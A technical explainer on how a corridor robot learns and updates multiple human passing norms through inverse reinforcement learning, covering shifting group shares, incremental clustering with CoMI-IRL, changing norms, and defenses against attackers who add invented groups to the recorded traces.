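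People may copy the robot. If it always keeps right, people will learn to keep right around it, and later recordings will seem to confirm its choice. Its designers should exclude traces from people who had just encountered the robot, or at least analyze them separately.

### Changing shares, new groups and moving norms

Suppose new tenants move into the building and the left norm's share rises. If the two types still behave as before, the robot doesn't have to learn them again. It can run EM on new traces and update only the responsibilities and the shares, leaving the reward functions as they are. In the corridor, even single anonymous passes are now enough, because the only unknown is the share:

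left type's share = (rate of left passes − 0.3) / 0.4

If half of the new passes are on the left, the estimated share rises to 50%, with a typical error of about 12 percentage points after 100 passes and 4 after 1,000. A pooled norm changes more slowly if the robot keeps adding to the same record. After 1,000 old passes, 100 new ones, half of them on the left, would raise the proportion of left passes only from 38% to 39%.

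The shortcut fails if behavior changes for some other reason. If construction makes right-norm people pass on the left 55% of the time, the formula gives the left norm a share of 70%, although nobody's norm has changed. A left-pass rate of 80% would imply an impossible share of 125%, so the designers would know that at least one type has changed or a new one has arrived.

Mone designed CoMI-IRL, which sorts traces before learning rewards, to add new behaviors without starting over:

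1. Retrain the network on old and new traces together, with a penalty for moving the old traces from their former positions.
2. Sort the old traces again, aiming for the same number of groups as before.
3. Assign each new trace to an old group if it lies close enough to that group's center.
4. Sort the remaining new traces into new groups, and learn rewards only for those.

In the test, Mone held back some of the behaviors at first and added them later. On Pusher, CoMI-IRL went from three groups to the correct six. On Reacher, it reached the same twelve groups as when it had all the data from the start. On the other three robots, it found too many groups, though the imitators' performance mostly did not suffer.

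This is a sensible way to handle newcomers, but it works badly when norms change. If drivers who used to keep 20 meters away gradually move to 25, their new traces may be close enough to join the old group, which keeps the reward function learned at 20. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that treats people's values as a changing hidden state, which the system observes only indirectly.

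Individuals also change norms. If the robot has seen someone pass on the right ten more times than on the left, and this person then adopts the left norm, the robot will need about 30 more passes before it considers the left norm more likely. Giving less weight to old passes speeds this up, but a robot that used only the last three would recognize just a third of left-norm people. Forgetting does the most harm for small groups, because they have few traces.

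### Why a minimum size can't keep attackers out

If a method accepts new groups, an attacker can add invented ones. Ignoring groups below a certain size doesn't solve this, because the attacker can make the invented groups as large as a real minority. Suppose 95 real people follow the right-hand norm and five follow the left-hand norm. An attacker who adds 25 invented people can divide them into five groups of five, each with its own norm, and nothing in the traces will distinguish these groups from the real group of five.

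Dmitriev and colleagues calculate how many candidates a method must then keep. If there are k real groups, the smallest makes up a fraction w of the data and outliers make up a fraction ε, a list that is sure to include every real group needs about

k + ε/w

entries. Here k is 2, ε is 20% and w is 4%, so the list needs seven entries, of which two are real. They also give an algorithm whose list is not much longer than necessary when the groups are far enough apart.

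A minimum group size of six would remove the five invented groups and the real one. The attacker could then regroup the invented people into four groups of six, but the five real people can't recruit a sixth. A minimum of 26 would exclude all the invented people, however they were grouped, but in the original corridor it would also have excluded all twenty people who follow the left norm. Any minimum would exclude some honest groups, and an attacker with enough invented people could still meet it.

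Keeping several norms in view helps here because the robot can keep a candidate on the list without letting it influence any decision. Seven candidates are not many to investigate. The designers need evidence from outside the traces, which they can look for in three main places.

**Identity checks** make it harder to add invented people to the record. If every code must belong to someone with a building pass, an attacker has to recruit 25 accomplices instead of adding 25 lines to a file. But real people can still exaggerate or coordinate, and visitors without a pass are left out of the record. The checks also carry the privacy risks of linked records.

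**Outside evidence of sanctions** matters because a central feature of a norm is that people object when someone breaks it. A real left-norm group should leave signs elsewhere, such as complaints to the building manager or a parent correcting a child. The evidence has to come from a source the attacker doesn't control, since someone who can invent passes can invent objections too. A lack of objections is harder to interpret. If the five people meet others 100 times in a month, the other person will pass on the right in about 68 of those meetings. If the five object to one in 20 of these passes, the chance of no objections that month is only 3%. If they object to one in 200, the chance is 71%, so a real group that rarely objects will usually look the same as an invented one.

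**Review by group members** means asking the people in a candidate group whether its norm is theirs. They can notice mistakes that no statistic would reveal, such as a left type that supposedly never lapses. But group membership is inferred from the same traces that the attacker has altered. If the left group contains 25 invented people and 20 real ones, the invented people can outvote the real ones online. Designers should therefore meet reviewers in person or find them through people they have already met. Even then, a few confident members may describe the norm as stricter than most of the group would.

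The more a norm would burden other people, the more proof designers should require before the robot follows it. Keeping left for one person who is alone in the corridor inconveniences nobody else, so the robot can do it based on that person's own passes. If a group wants the corridor closed for an hour each day, some of its members should have to come forward. Some real groups will be unable to do this, for instance if following the norm would mark people as members of a persecuted religion. The designers can't distinguish such a group from a fake one, so they have to decide whether they would rather accept an unnecessary rule or break a real one.
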